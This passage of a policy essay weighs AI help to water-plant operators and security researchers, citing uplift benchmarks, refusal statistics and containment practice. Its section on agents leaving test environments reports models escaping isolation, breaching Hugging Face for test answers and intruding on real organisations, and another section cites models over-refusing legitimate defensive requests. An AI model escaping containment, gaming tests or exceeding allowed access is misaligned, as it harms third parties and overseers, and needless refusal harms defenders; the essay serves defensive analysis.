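That conclusion is a judgement, and the agencies published no measurements to support it. They didn't name the AI models, say how they knew that AI had written the scripts, or estimate how long the same attackers would have needed without it. They also didn't identify the attackers, so nobody outside government can tell whether AI gave novices a new ability or saved professionals some time.

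Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, thinks it was largely the former. He told Greig that AI had made it easier for people who couldn't write a working script themselves to get one from a published flaw, and that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". Frenos sells security testing to plants, so it benefits when they worry, but Proctor's account fits what the agencies described.

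The agencies responded by publishing more information, including signs of intrusion that owners should look for, although some of it could help the attackers avoid detection.

### What the laboratory tests measured

Several groups have tested how well AI models handle industrial systems. None of the tests compared people who had AI with similar people who didn't, so none measures uplift directly. The tests show what the models can do, which can be used to estimate what different users would gain.

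In summer 2025, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 could save its researchers time in re-enacting attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of multiple weeks. The purpose was defensive, since operators who can replay an attack quickly can check whether a change to their plant's defences worked.

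The researchers were experts, and they had built tools that let the model act on the network. Anthropic doesn't say whether the three hours include the time spent building them. When one of those tools failed, the model switched to another known technique on its own, so it did some of the experts' troubleshooting as well as their typing. Anthropic no longer counts Sonnet 4 among its frontier models.

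*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks in a more specialised setting, the digital substations that switch and protect parts of the power grid. Thirty tasks involved reading configuration files, 30 analysing recorded network traffic and 21 acting on live but emulated equipment. GPT-5.1 solved 86.4% overall and the small GPT-5 nano solved 43.3%. The models were good at reading files and much worse at changing a live system, where they lost track of what they had done or sent commands to the wrong place.

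Specialised tools removed much of that difficulty. GPT-5.1 solved 60.1% of the live tasks without them and 98.1% with them. The models had therefore struggled partly because they lacked good tools, and anyone who builds such tools can share them. However, emulated devices are more forgiving than real ones, and Keppler and colleagues don't claim that the results carry over to real protective relays. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT 5.5, by the time of the next test.

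That test, reported in *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), used four real commercial controllers, each connected in turn to four simulated processes such as heating and tank filling. Each model started with a network connection to the controller, a description of the process, a harmful goal and general-purpose public software. It had no information about how the controller communicated or which of its values mattered. To succeed, it had to hold the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds. Five models each made three attempts at all 16 combinations of controller and process, for a total of 240 runs.

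| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, out of 16 | Combinations with three successes, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The models succeeded in 75 runs, or 31.3%, and GPT 5.5 accounted for half of those successes. The runs averaged about half an hour. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so a low score may partly reflect a model's caution. AI companies have released stronger models since the study came out in August, and it didn't include Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The figures are best read as a minimum for what the strongest models can now do.

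Most of what GPT 5.5 did in these runs would count as uplift for someone with no knowledge of controllers, who would have got almost nowhere alone. They would still need to reach a controller and set up the software around the model, which the researchers had done here. An expert might mostly save time, but the study gives no way to estimate how much.

Zhou and colleagues plan to release their general framework and results, but are withholding runnable attack scripts and the exact commands that succeeded on real controllers. The models used only public tools, and the researchers did not claim to have found any new flaws. They evidently think a working sequence of commands could still do harm, and they are right.

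### Reconnaissance and physical effect

Reconnaissance means finding a system and learning how it works. Making a pump overfill a tank, and keep overfilling it despite corrections from the controls, is a separate task that requires knowledge of the process. The evidence on AI is quite different for these two tasks.

Evidence on reconnaissance comes from real attacks. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advisory describes attackers studying controllers and testing their tools, probably to prepare for later disruption. The attackers read data on controllers and also changed it, possibly as a trial. But a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

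The July attacks on water utilities had physical effects, but they provide little evidence about what AI contributes, because an attacker who finds an exposed controller with a default password hardly needs AI.

Proctor argues that reconnaissance is the first half of an operation and that the second half takes little effort once the first is done. In *PLCBench*, which recorded where each run stopped, this was nearly right for the strongest model, GPT 5.5, but wrong for most of the models. In 98 of the 240 runs, the model never read data from the controller. In 137 it got as far as changing a value that the process used, and in 75 of those it went on to hold the process in the harmful state. GPT 5.5 took this last step in 38 of the 40 runs where it had changed a value, against 37 of 97 for the other four models together.

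The failures to connect are not very reassuring either. Nearly every run with two of the controllers connected, but only 12 of 60 runs with the other two did. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the real controllers with a software version that used one common protocol, all 60 runs reached the point of changing the process, and half succeeded. An unfamiliar protocol slows a model down, but a plant shouldn't rely on it for defence.

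More detailed process readings also helped the models, raising the share of process changes that led to success from 44.2% to 64.0% in a matched set of runs. This gives the town another reason to send its chlorine readings out through a one-way gateway. Zhou and colleagues recommend that permission to watch a process should not include permission to change it.

Other laboratory work supports the same conclusion. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios when the consulting firm Booz Allen tested them in an isolated industrial laboratory in October. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, a model reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. The models also moved physical equipment, whereas the processes in *PLCBench* were simulated.

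Moving equipment in a laboratory falls far short of causing a disaster at a refinery. Each process in *PLCBench* had a single controller, and the study didn't examine damage to equipment, effects across a whole plant or what operators would do. An attack on the refinery vessel would have to get past its safety system, relief valve and operators. A small pump house may have fewer of these protections, so the laboratory results are more worrying for the town than for the refinery.

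### What good practice would stop

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. It still described "an uplift in capability", because AI tools work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run.

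The apparent contradiction between these findings goes away if uplift includes time saved. An attacker who could already have found an unprotected connection, given a month, can now look for one in every town in the state. The modem in the pump house is the kind of oversight that, the NCSC warned, might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now come to light in minutes.

The NCSC also said that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, but that covers organisations in many sectors, most of which can patch faster than a plant can. Plants can take their controllers off the internet instead, but many still haven't, so preventable attacks can still damage them.

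On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI's warning concerns break-ins and stolen data, names no victims and describes no physical effect on a plant. It is therefore strong evidence that attackers now use AI routinely, but weak evidence about the danger to pumps and turbines.

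Some of the FBI's advice also needs adapting for plants. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the bureau wants basic containment, such as isolating a system, to be automatic, with staff review afterwards. That makes sense for a billing clerk's computer, but isolating the operator screen during a chlorine alarm would cause a loss of view. A plant could automatically isolate its connection to the office network and leave decisions about the control network to a person.

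The British assessment may already be shifting. The NCSC's chief executive expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. In early December the agency also published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The advice on good practice still applies, but plants that have delayed basic security measures have less time to put them in place.

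### If attackers can use open models

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run it on their own computers and train it not to refuse requests. The developer can't undo the release. Many people conclude that limits on closed models, which run only on their developers' terms, are pointless because attackers will switch to an open model and only honest engineers will face refusals.

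The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which partly supports this. The resellers sell unauthorised access to models hosted by someone else. Attackers' use of resellers shows that limits on closed models can be evaded, but also that some attackers find open models inadequate or inconvenient.

How much an attacker loses by switching depends on the task. Keppler and colleagues tested the open-weight Qwen3.5 alongside GPT-5.1:

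| Task | GPT-5.1 (closed) | Qwen3.5 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading configuration files | 95.7% | 80.5% |
| Analysing recorded network traffic | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Acting on live emulated equipment | 60.1% | 25.5% |
| Acting on live emulated equipment, with specialised tools | 98.1% | 82.4% |

If a closed model refused to analyse a traffic recording, an attacker could use Qwen3.5 and do just as well. The refusal would mostly inconvenience engineers trying to find out why their network is malfunctioning. On live equipment, the closed model was more than twice as good, so a limit there would have hindered the attacker. Good tools narrowed that gap, so such a limit may not stay effective for long.

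Frenos found a larger gap in planning. It had ten models make 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan from information about a target. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while the best open-weight model succeeded 36.2% of the time. The best American open-weight model scored 5.2%. But three other models, which Frenos considered to be at the frontier, scored between 17.9% and 31.9%, below the best open-weight model. Frenos didn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't check whether refusals, weak planning or the test's fairly simple set-up explain those scores. It also didn't try to carry out any of the plans.

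In *PLCBench* the difference was bigger. Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from Chinese companies known for releasing open-weight models, succeeded in 19% and 10% of runs, against 79% for GPT 5.5. Retrying with a weaker model helped less than one might expect, since Kimi K2.7 failed all three attempts at 12 of the 16 combinations. Still, it did slightly better overall than the closed Sonnet 5, so a limit on every closed model would have stopped some help no better than what attackers could get elsewhere.

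The objection is about the baseline for measuring uplift. If attackers already have a good open model, a closed one adds only the difference between the two. That difference is close to zero for tasks such as explaining an advisory or reading a configuration file, so refusing them gains nothing and deprives defenders of help. But if a closed model can do something on live equipment that no open model can, withholding that help from strangers is worthwhile, even though it won't work forever.

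A limit on closed models probably delays attackers by only months, because open models keep improving. That is long enough for a town to find its modem and disconnect it, and for a vendor to finish a patch it has already started, but not nearly long enough to replace controllers that stay in service for 15 years. The limit therefore does the most good if plant owners get help during those months, including from the same closed models.

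## Which AI help to plant operators is defensible

Limits on closed models give plants some time, and meanwhile the town's manager and contractor will both have plenty of questions for an AI model. Many of the answers couldn't hurt anyone, even if the model was wrong or the person asking was lying, but a few could lead to badly treated water entering the mains.

### Five questions about a request

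The sector's norms are older than chatbots, but they suggest five questions that an AI developer can ask about any request for help with a control system:

1. Who has authority over the system? A change to a safety system needs a manager's approval, and a security test needs the owner's permission.
2. What could the help change physically? Plants rank safety above everything else, so a wrong dose is far worse than a wrong summary.
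3. Can somebody undo a mistake? A backup restores a controller's program, but it can't bring back water that has already left the works.
4. How much uplift would the help give a stranger?
5. Does a fix or workaround exist? If it does, the owner can act on what the model explains. If it doesn't, the details of a flaw may be more useful to an attacker.

Authority is the hardest of these to establish in a chat window, but it often doesn't matter. The model can answer anyone if a mistake would do no damage and a stranger would gain nothing from the answer. Authority becomes decisive when the help could move equipment or give a stranger a new ability.

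In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose deciding whether to refuse a request without considering the user's stated intent. They judge the request by what it contributes to an attack, how risky and technically complex it is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need such help. Starting with the content makes sense because anyone can claim good intentions. But the same command in a plant can be maintenance when the contractor sends it and sabotage when someone else does, and the content alone doesn't show which.

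Seven kinds of help to the town's water works, in rising order of risk, come out like this:

| Help | What an honest mistake could do | Can the town undo it? | Uplift to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining an advisory | Mislead the manager about what to ask the contractor | Yes | Almost none |
| Matching it to an inventory | Miss an affected controller | Yes, by checking the equipment | Small |
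| Ranking patches | Leave the worse flaw open until the next outage | Yes, unless an attacker uses the flaw first | Small |
| Reading logs | Raise false alarms or overlook an intruder | Mostly | Small |
| Drafting controller code | Cause a wrong dose, if someone loads the draft | Yes, until someone loads it | Small for ordinary control code |
| Advising during an incident | Lead a tired operator to stop the wrong pump | Sometimes | Depends on the advice |
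| Writing to a live controller | Cause a wrong dose at once | Not after the water has left | Large |

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The main official advice on AI in plants is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. Under its four voluntary principles, owners should understand AI and its particular risks, consider whether a given use in OT is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

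The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. They place language models mostly on the office side of the Purdue model, at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. They expect narrower predictive models that learn from sensor readings nearer the equipment, and some modern PLCs already run small ones.

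Models have improved a lot in the year since, which weakens the reliability argument. But safety engineers need to know how often and in what ways a function will fail, and they can't determine that just from knowing that a model is usually right. CISA and its partners also note that auditors may struggle to trace an AI system's decisions, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining those decisions are good enough for OT.

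The agencies distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. A plant can put a passive system's recommendations through its usual change procedure. With an active system, a problem can escalate before the operators notice it, so the agencies want points at which a person has to step in. They also want owners to set minimum performance levels below which the plant stops using the AI, and to make sure the plant can go back to ordinary automation or manual control. Staff have to keep practising running the equipment by hand, because people who rely on AI may lose the skill.

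The guidance includes an invented example of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that the owner might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, particularly if staff have cut back inspections because they trust the predictions.

CISA and its partners wrote their guidance for owners deciding what to install in their own plants, so they could assume their readers had authority over the plant. An AI developer can't assume this, because the same question may come from an operator or from somebody pretending to be one. The guidance is most useful for assessing physical effect and reversibility, and is of little use for assessing uplift, which is how much the AI's help would add to an attacker's capabilities.

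### Inventories and patch lists

Explaining a public advisory is safe for anyone, as the previous section argued. Matching it to the town's equipment is a different concern because the town reveals what it runs by asking. CISA says inventories, network diagrams and logic drawings stay valuable to attackers for years, and advises against sharing sensitive data with models that outside parties host. The town only has to share a model number and a software version, not its network drawing. A contractor who pastes in the equipment lists of twenty named towns takes a much bigger risk.

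The most likely mistake is a missed match. For example, the inventory may give the version installed in 2009 even though the contractor has since updated the PLC. Someone can catch that by checking the controller. The model can't find a modem that isn't in the inventory, so it should also ask about remote connections.

When the model ranks patches, it should first consider who can reach each device, because most advisories carry a high severity rating. If the operator screen lacks 40 patches and an internet-connected PLC lacks one, disconnecting the PLC's modem may belong at the top. The model should explain each ranking so the contractor can spot a wrong assumption before choosing what to do in the one outage available.

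An outsider who has stolen a plant's inventory could use a ranking of its flaws to choose where to attack. The model can limit this risk by saying what to fix and how to protect it, without explaining how an attacker would use each flaw. The owner loses very little from that omission.

### Reading logs

In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, as an intrusion detector. They gave it recorded messages in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, with each message reduced to a few features such as type, length and timing. The model labelled every message normal or critical and gave a short reason. It was passive, so it couldn't block traffic or send commands.

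On the older of two public datasets, the model caught every critical message and was right 98.2% of the time, but conventional detectors trained on the same data did better, the best reaching 99.9%. On the newer dataset, the model caught 96.3% of critical messages, against 88.2% for the best conventional detector. This second comparison may be unreliable because the published scores are inconsistent. The conventional detectors' scores imply that about a fifth of the test messages were critical, while the language model's scores imply about two fifths, although all of them were supposedly tested on the same messages.

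Attacks were far more common in the test data than they are in a plant. More than half of the messages in the older dataset were critical, whereas the town may go years without a critical message. The model's scores on that dataset imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of normal messages. If the operator screen and the PLC exchange one message a second, or 86,400 a day, a 4% error rate would produce nearly 3,500 false alarms a day. Even a rate of one in a thousand would produce 86, and a town's only operator would soon stop reading them. This is why CISA tells owners to compare an AI system's false alarms with the number of real events they expect.

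Grouping similar alerts would help, because the model would tend to flag the same routine message repeatedly and an engineer could silence it once. But an attacker's message might look just like the silenced one.

A language model is more useful after something odd has happened. Suppose one in ten unexplained shutdowns is caused by an attack, and the model flags 96% of attacks and 4% of ordinary faults. Out of 1,000 shutdowns, it would flag 96 attacks and 36 faults, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be correct. Real shutdowns are harder to classify than Modbus messages, and Kong and colleagues expect performance to fall on finer distinctions than normal and critical. But even a second opinion that was right half as often could have helped the engineers at the Saudi refinery in June 2017.

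An outsider gains little from AI help with reading a plant's logs. Anyone who has a recording of the plant's network traffic has already got into the plant or obtained the recording from someone who has, and an open model can analyse it about as well as a closed one.

### Drafting controller code

A PLC runs its program in a loop. On each pass, called a scan, it reads its inputs, works through the program and sets its outputs. Its outputs can therefore be wrong for a few scans and then right again, and a test that checks only the final outputs will miss the error.

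In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 301 programming tasks that compares a model's program with a correct one after every scan. They tested eight models in September 2026. When the models had one attempt at each task, 84.9% of their programs compiled, meaning that the software tools accepted them as valid code, but only 74.6% behaved correctly. For GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, 96.7% compiled and 84.4% behaved correctly. The test included none of the strongest models now available, so current error rates are probably lower.

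The models got 87% of the tasks right when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, but only 49% when it had more than 80. The longest reference program had 170 lines, and a real plant's program can be far longer.

Among the programs that ran but behaved wrongly, the most common mistakes were in updating outputs, in arithmetic and limits, and in timing. Some programs did not store an earlier state. At the water works, a draft with that fault might correctly stop the dosing pump when the chlorine gets too high, but start it again as soon as the reading falls. The town's specification requires the pump to stay off until a worker presses reset. The draft would still compile, and it would pass a quick test in which somebody raises the reading and watches the pump stop.

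Chen and colleagues measured how much such quick tests miss. Of 157 faulty programs from five of the models, 98 produced the right outputs on the final scan, and checking every fifth scan still missed 34. Many of those brief errors would not affect a slow chlorine pump, but they could matter on a fast machine.

The researchers also had each model write five versions, repair the ones that didn't compile, and choose among them using tests it had written beforehand. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%. But if the model misinterprets the specification, the same error may appear in both its code and its tests. The town would do better to have the contractor write the expected results from the plant's own documents and then run the draft on a spare controller. Even a perfect score would show only that the program meets its specification in the cases tested, not that the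 specification is safe.

AI can also write code that works, but for a different maker's controller. Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026), in *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, examined 883 AI-written scripts, each meant for a particular maker's equipment. By their main estimate, 14.2% tried to communicate using a software library whose documentation doesn't list that maker, and by their broadest count, 20.4% did. Nearly all the mismatched scripts in a smaller sample used real libraries and functions, so a check for invented code wouldn't have caught them.

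Those percentages don't carry over to plants, because the scripts were attack scripts from an earlier study and Rashid and colleagues inferred the intended maker from file names. On the scripts where they could compare the two methods, inferring the maker from the script's text instead roughly halved the mismatch rate. Still, a contractor could easily run into the same mistake. A script that should back up the PLC's program may fail to connect, which is a nuisance during routine work but a serious problem in an emergency. The contractor can avoid this by giving the model the exact product and version, and by testing the script on a spare PLC before anyone needs it.

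With those checks, an assistant can defensibly draft ordinary control code even for an unverified user. A stranger can't load the draft without access to a controller, and a program that doses chlorine correctly is of no use to an attacker. The assistant should still refuse to write code designed to hide a change from the operators.

### Advising during an incident

An engineer can test draft code for a week, but an operator in the middle of an attack may act within a minute on a model's advice, which may be based on readings that the attacker has falsified. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July CISA and the FBI had seen Iranian hackers alter controllers' programs so that equipment could become unsafe without alerting the operators. In that situation, a model that reasons perfectly from the operator's screen would still give bad advice. It should first ask what someone at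 the equipment can see and measure. CISA similarly recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

The model can still help a lot. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) describes an attack during which the water tower kept the town supplied. An operator in that position urgently needs to know how long the tower will last. If it holds 150,000 usable gallons and the town uses 12,500 an hour, it will last 12 hours, less whatever the fire department needs in reserve. The operator can check that calculation on paper. With 12 hours available, there is no reason to rush a restart.

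In general, the model should suggest steps that the operator can reverse, such as disconnecting the modem, before steps that might not be reversible, such as resetting the PLC. The model can list tests that help determine whether the water is safe to drink, but the operator and the state's drinking-water officials have to make that decision.

Refusing to help also does harm. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during a US contest in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. They refused 18.9% of requests about responding to an incident and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack. The three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current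 models.

The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention from the first group, refusals fell to 13.7%. A model has good reason not to put much trust in a claim of authorisation it can't check, but that is no reason to treat an honest explanation as a sign of guilt.

### Writing to a live controller

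Here the model, or software acting on its instructions, directly changes the set point or the program. The change affects the physical process immediately, and a stranger with the same ability would have most of what an attack requires. An AI developer shouldn't offer this ability to someone whose authority it can't establish.

For an owner with clear authority, the decision is more evenly balanced. CISA and its partners advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, but they don't rule it out. They prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving it standing access. In spring 2026 many of the same agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance on AI agents, which act on their own. NSA (2026) presented it as a guide to the risks of such agents in critical infrastructure. In its own notice, CISA (2026) named the risks of agents gaining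 more access than intended, unexpected behaviour, and gaps in accountability.

A cautious version at the water works might let the AI propose a chlorine set point between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre. The PLC would reject anything outside that range, a worker would approve each change, and the last approved value would stay in force if the connection failed. A mistake within those limits would do little harm. The fixed range in the PLC is more dependable than the worker's approval. If the model makes 50 proposals a week and 99% are good, the worker sees about one bad proposal every two weeks and will probably be approving them by habit when it arrives.

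The town would also gain almost nothing, because its PLC already controls the chlorine well. A large treatment plant that could save energy by adjusting dozens of pumps has a better reason to consider giving a language model a path to the controllers, and has engineers who can design the limits. The plant should first check whether a conventional control program would save as much.

### Locked out at two in the morning

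Suppose the operator on call finds that the PLC no longer accepts the password. The chlorine level is slowly rising, and the contractor isn't answering the phone. The operator asks an AI model how to get past the password and truthfully says that the plant belongs to the town, but an impostor could type the same message.

Such lockouts have happened. In the July attacks, intruders remotely changed controllers' passwords and network addresses, according to The Hacker News (2026). CISA's *Defending OT Operations Against Ongoing Pro-Russia Hacktivist Activity* (2024) describes how intruders also locked out water operators in early 2024. A few tanks overflowed, but most of the utilities switched to manual control and soon restored normal operation.

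The operator most urgently needs to control the chlorine, which doesn't require the password. The model can tell the operator to switch the dosing pump to manual or cut its power, test the water by hand, and work out how long the water in the tower will last. It should treat the lockout as a possible attack and advise the operator to disconnect the modem, record what the screen shows, and report the incident. It can also help find the manufacturer's emergency line and the latest backup. A remote impostor can't use advice about a switch in the pump house, so the model can give all of this help without knowing who is asking.

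A flat refusal to help with a lost controller password might push the operator towards something worse. Dragos' *The Trojan Horse Malware & Password "Cracking" Ecosystem Targeting Industrial Operators* describes a fictional engineer who can't open a controller's program because the colleague who set the password has retired. The engineer buys a password-recovery program advertised online. Dragos examined the program, which is real, and found that it recovered the password but also infected the computer it ran on. Dragos recommends asking the vendor for help. A model should decline to recover the password but warn the operator about such programs.

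The case for declining depends on how much harm it would do to go without the password until morning. Suppose, with invented figures, that manual dosing overnight costs the town $500 in overtime, while an impostor who gets past a password somewhere causes $200,000 of damage. Giving the bypass to everyone who asks then does more good than harm only if fewer than one in 401 is an impostor. If the plant had no manual controls, and a refusal led one genuine operator in ten to a $200,000 emergency, refusing a genuine operator would cost $20,000 on average and the threshold would be one in 11.

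Nobody knows the real proportion of impostors, but several things favour declining. An impostor may be able to reuse the method on every controller of the same model. A genuine operator can get the same help from the vendor, which can check the customer's records. The bypass might also go wrong, for example by erasing the program when the only backup is in the contractor's office. But when a method is already easy to find, a refusal stops few attackers and mostly delays the operator.

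At a plant with manual controls, the model should decline to help with the bypass but help with everything else. The decision is harder when a plant can't run manually and its vendor is available only during office hours. Refusing could then contribute to damage, and identity checks that the owner completed before the emergency would be far more useful than anything the operator could say during it.

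## Which AI help to security researchers is defensible

A security researcher may have a good reason to want a password bypass, even though a model should decline to give the same bypass to a locked-out operator. Somebody, often an outsider, has to find a bypass before the vendor can fix it. But a method that works on the researcher's bench will probably work at every plant with the same controller.

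"Security research" can mean anything from reading about an old attack to breaking into a working plant with the owner's consent. The five questions about operators' requests also apply to researchers' requests, but the answers differ too much between kinds of work for one rule to cover all researchers. The table lists the sector's norms for each kind of work and the AI help that seems defensible when the developer hasn't checked who is asking.

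| Work | Permission | Place | Reporting | AI help to an unverified user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a past incident | None | Anywhere | None | Full explanation |
| Reviewing code | A right to have the code | The researcher's own computer | New flaws go to whoever maintains the code | Finding weak points and fixing them |
| Analysing a device one owns | Ownership of that device | A bench with no outside connection | New flaws go to the vendor or a coordinator | Explaining the design, the manual and odd behaviour |
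| Confirming a flaw | Same as above | Same as above | A private report with evidence | Planning a safe check and judging the result |
| Building a demonstration | Same as above | A bench or test bed | Only the vendor and coordinator see it | Very little |
| Testing a plant | Written consent from everyone whose systems the test touches | A test bed first | The owner, then the vendor if a product is at fault | Planning and paperwork, with no action on live equipment |

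A model reviewing code can't tell whose code it is. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched a programme for verified security users, notes that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come before a patch or an attack. The model can still help, because a list of weak points with corrected code is most useful to someone who can change the product. Anthropic's equivalent scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, treats reviewing code and patching known issues as everyday work that needs no special access.

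The line between confirming a flaw and demonstrating it is harder to draw. Confirming it means finding out whether, say, the password check fails on this one device. A demonstration is something another person can run to get the same result. A researcher who has confirmed a flaw usually has a rough demonstration already, and a vendor may need to see it. But the vendor doesn't need a polished tool that works on every version it has sold, and such a tool would help an attacker. A model should therefore decline to turn a rough demonstration into that kind of tool for a stranger.

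### Why tests move off the live plant

*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes three accidents that testers caused. In two of them, someone was only checking which devices were on the network. At one site, the check activated a nine-foot robotic arm, which swung half a turn while a person was in the room, luckily out of reach. At a chip factory, the check froze a control system and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. In the third accident, consultants hired to test a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

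None of these people was trying to break anything. Duggan explains that control systems often have old processors and slow networks, which an ordinary test can overload, and that sloppy programming may go unnoticed until a test sends the device something unusual. CPNI, then Britain's centre for protecting national infrastructure, also warns in its guidance that various control systems will malfunction or stop when someone runs security tools on the network.

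Duggan's examples are more than twenty years old, and most newer controllers are probably sturdier. But plants keep equipment for decades, and a tester may not learn that a device is fragile until it fails.

A test bed, which is a laboratory copy or simulation of a plant, avoids most of this danger. One for the town water works might need only a spare PLC, an operator screen and a small pump moving water between two buckets. A tester could crash it repeatedly without interrupting anyone's water supply. The Pacific Northwest researchers who used AI to re-enact attacks also worked on a simulated water plant.

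NIST recommends a risk analysis to decide whether to test on the live system, an offline replica or a laboratory system. If a test must use live equipment, the owner may need to take it offline first, and should do so during a planned outage if possible. The testers should have experience with OT and understand the particular plant's hazards. Because such people are scarce, NIST recommends an independent team but drops its usual requirement for one, even at the plants where a failure would do the most harm. Duggan adds that operators must know about the test, and that if the plant can be run by hand, people who can run it that way must be present.

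A test bed contains only what its builders thought to include, so it won't have an undocumented modem, and someone still has to examine the real site. Duggan prefers methods that put no traffic on the live network, such as reading configuration records and tracing the wires by hand. A model can help a lot with this by comparing the records with the plant's drawings and listing any mismatches.

AI strengthens the case for using a test bed. An AI agent can send far more messages in a minute than a person, and on an old network the volume alone may cause a failure. The agent could also cause several failures before the tester noticed the first.

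### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 the two best-known AI developers disclosed that their own tests had not stayed contained. OpenAI (2026) reported that during an internal test of hacking ability, its models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

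OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to three real organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests had left them connected, so they didn't have to break out. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

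When there were signs that a target was real, the oldest model kept going, another considered the possibility but rejected it, and the newest stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern encouraging but cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation also found agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions online.

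Neither company describes any effect on physical equipment. Still, anyone who lets an agent loose on a test bed full of controllers should take some precautions from these incidents:

- Check the isolation from inside the test bed before each test. Anthropic and its supplier both believed their environment was sealed, just as many plant managers believe theirs is.
- Remove the real plant's names, addresses and passwords from the copy. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company.
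- Tell the agent which systems it may touch. Anthropic thinks this would probably have prevented the incidents, but an instruction can't replace a barrier.
- Have someone watch the test who is able and willing to stop it. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

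A test bed is easier to isolate than a plant in one way, since no contractor needs to connect to it at night. But the strongest models run on their developers' computers, so an agent that uses one needs a connection out of the laboratory, and a one-way gateway won't work because messages must travel both ways. The researcher can run a weaker model locally, or allow a single connection to the model's provider and block everything else. The second option relies on the blocking software, which is the kind of barrier that OpenAI's models got through.

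These tests ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, which Anthropic says would have blocked what its models did. That is reassuring about most users, but less so about verified researchers, for whom developers relax some of these safeguards.

If the test bed includes real moving equipment, people can get hurt even if it is perfectly isolated. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires anyone who uses its models for high-risk physical actions to have a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits on things like speed or pressure, so that they hold whatever the model does.

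### What an owner can permit

The town can let a researcher test its spare PLC to destruction, but it can't give permission on behalf of the next town, which has bought the same model and has its own residents to think about. Several common arrangements make this limit less clear.

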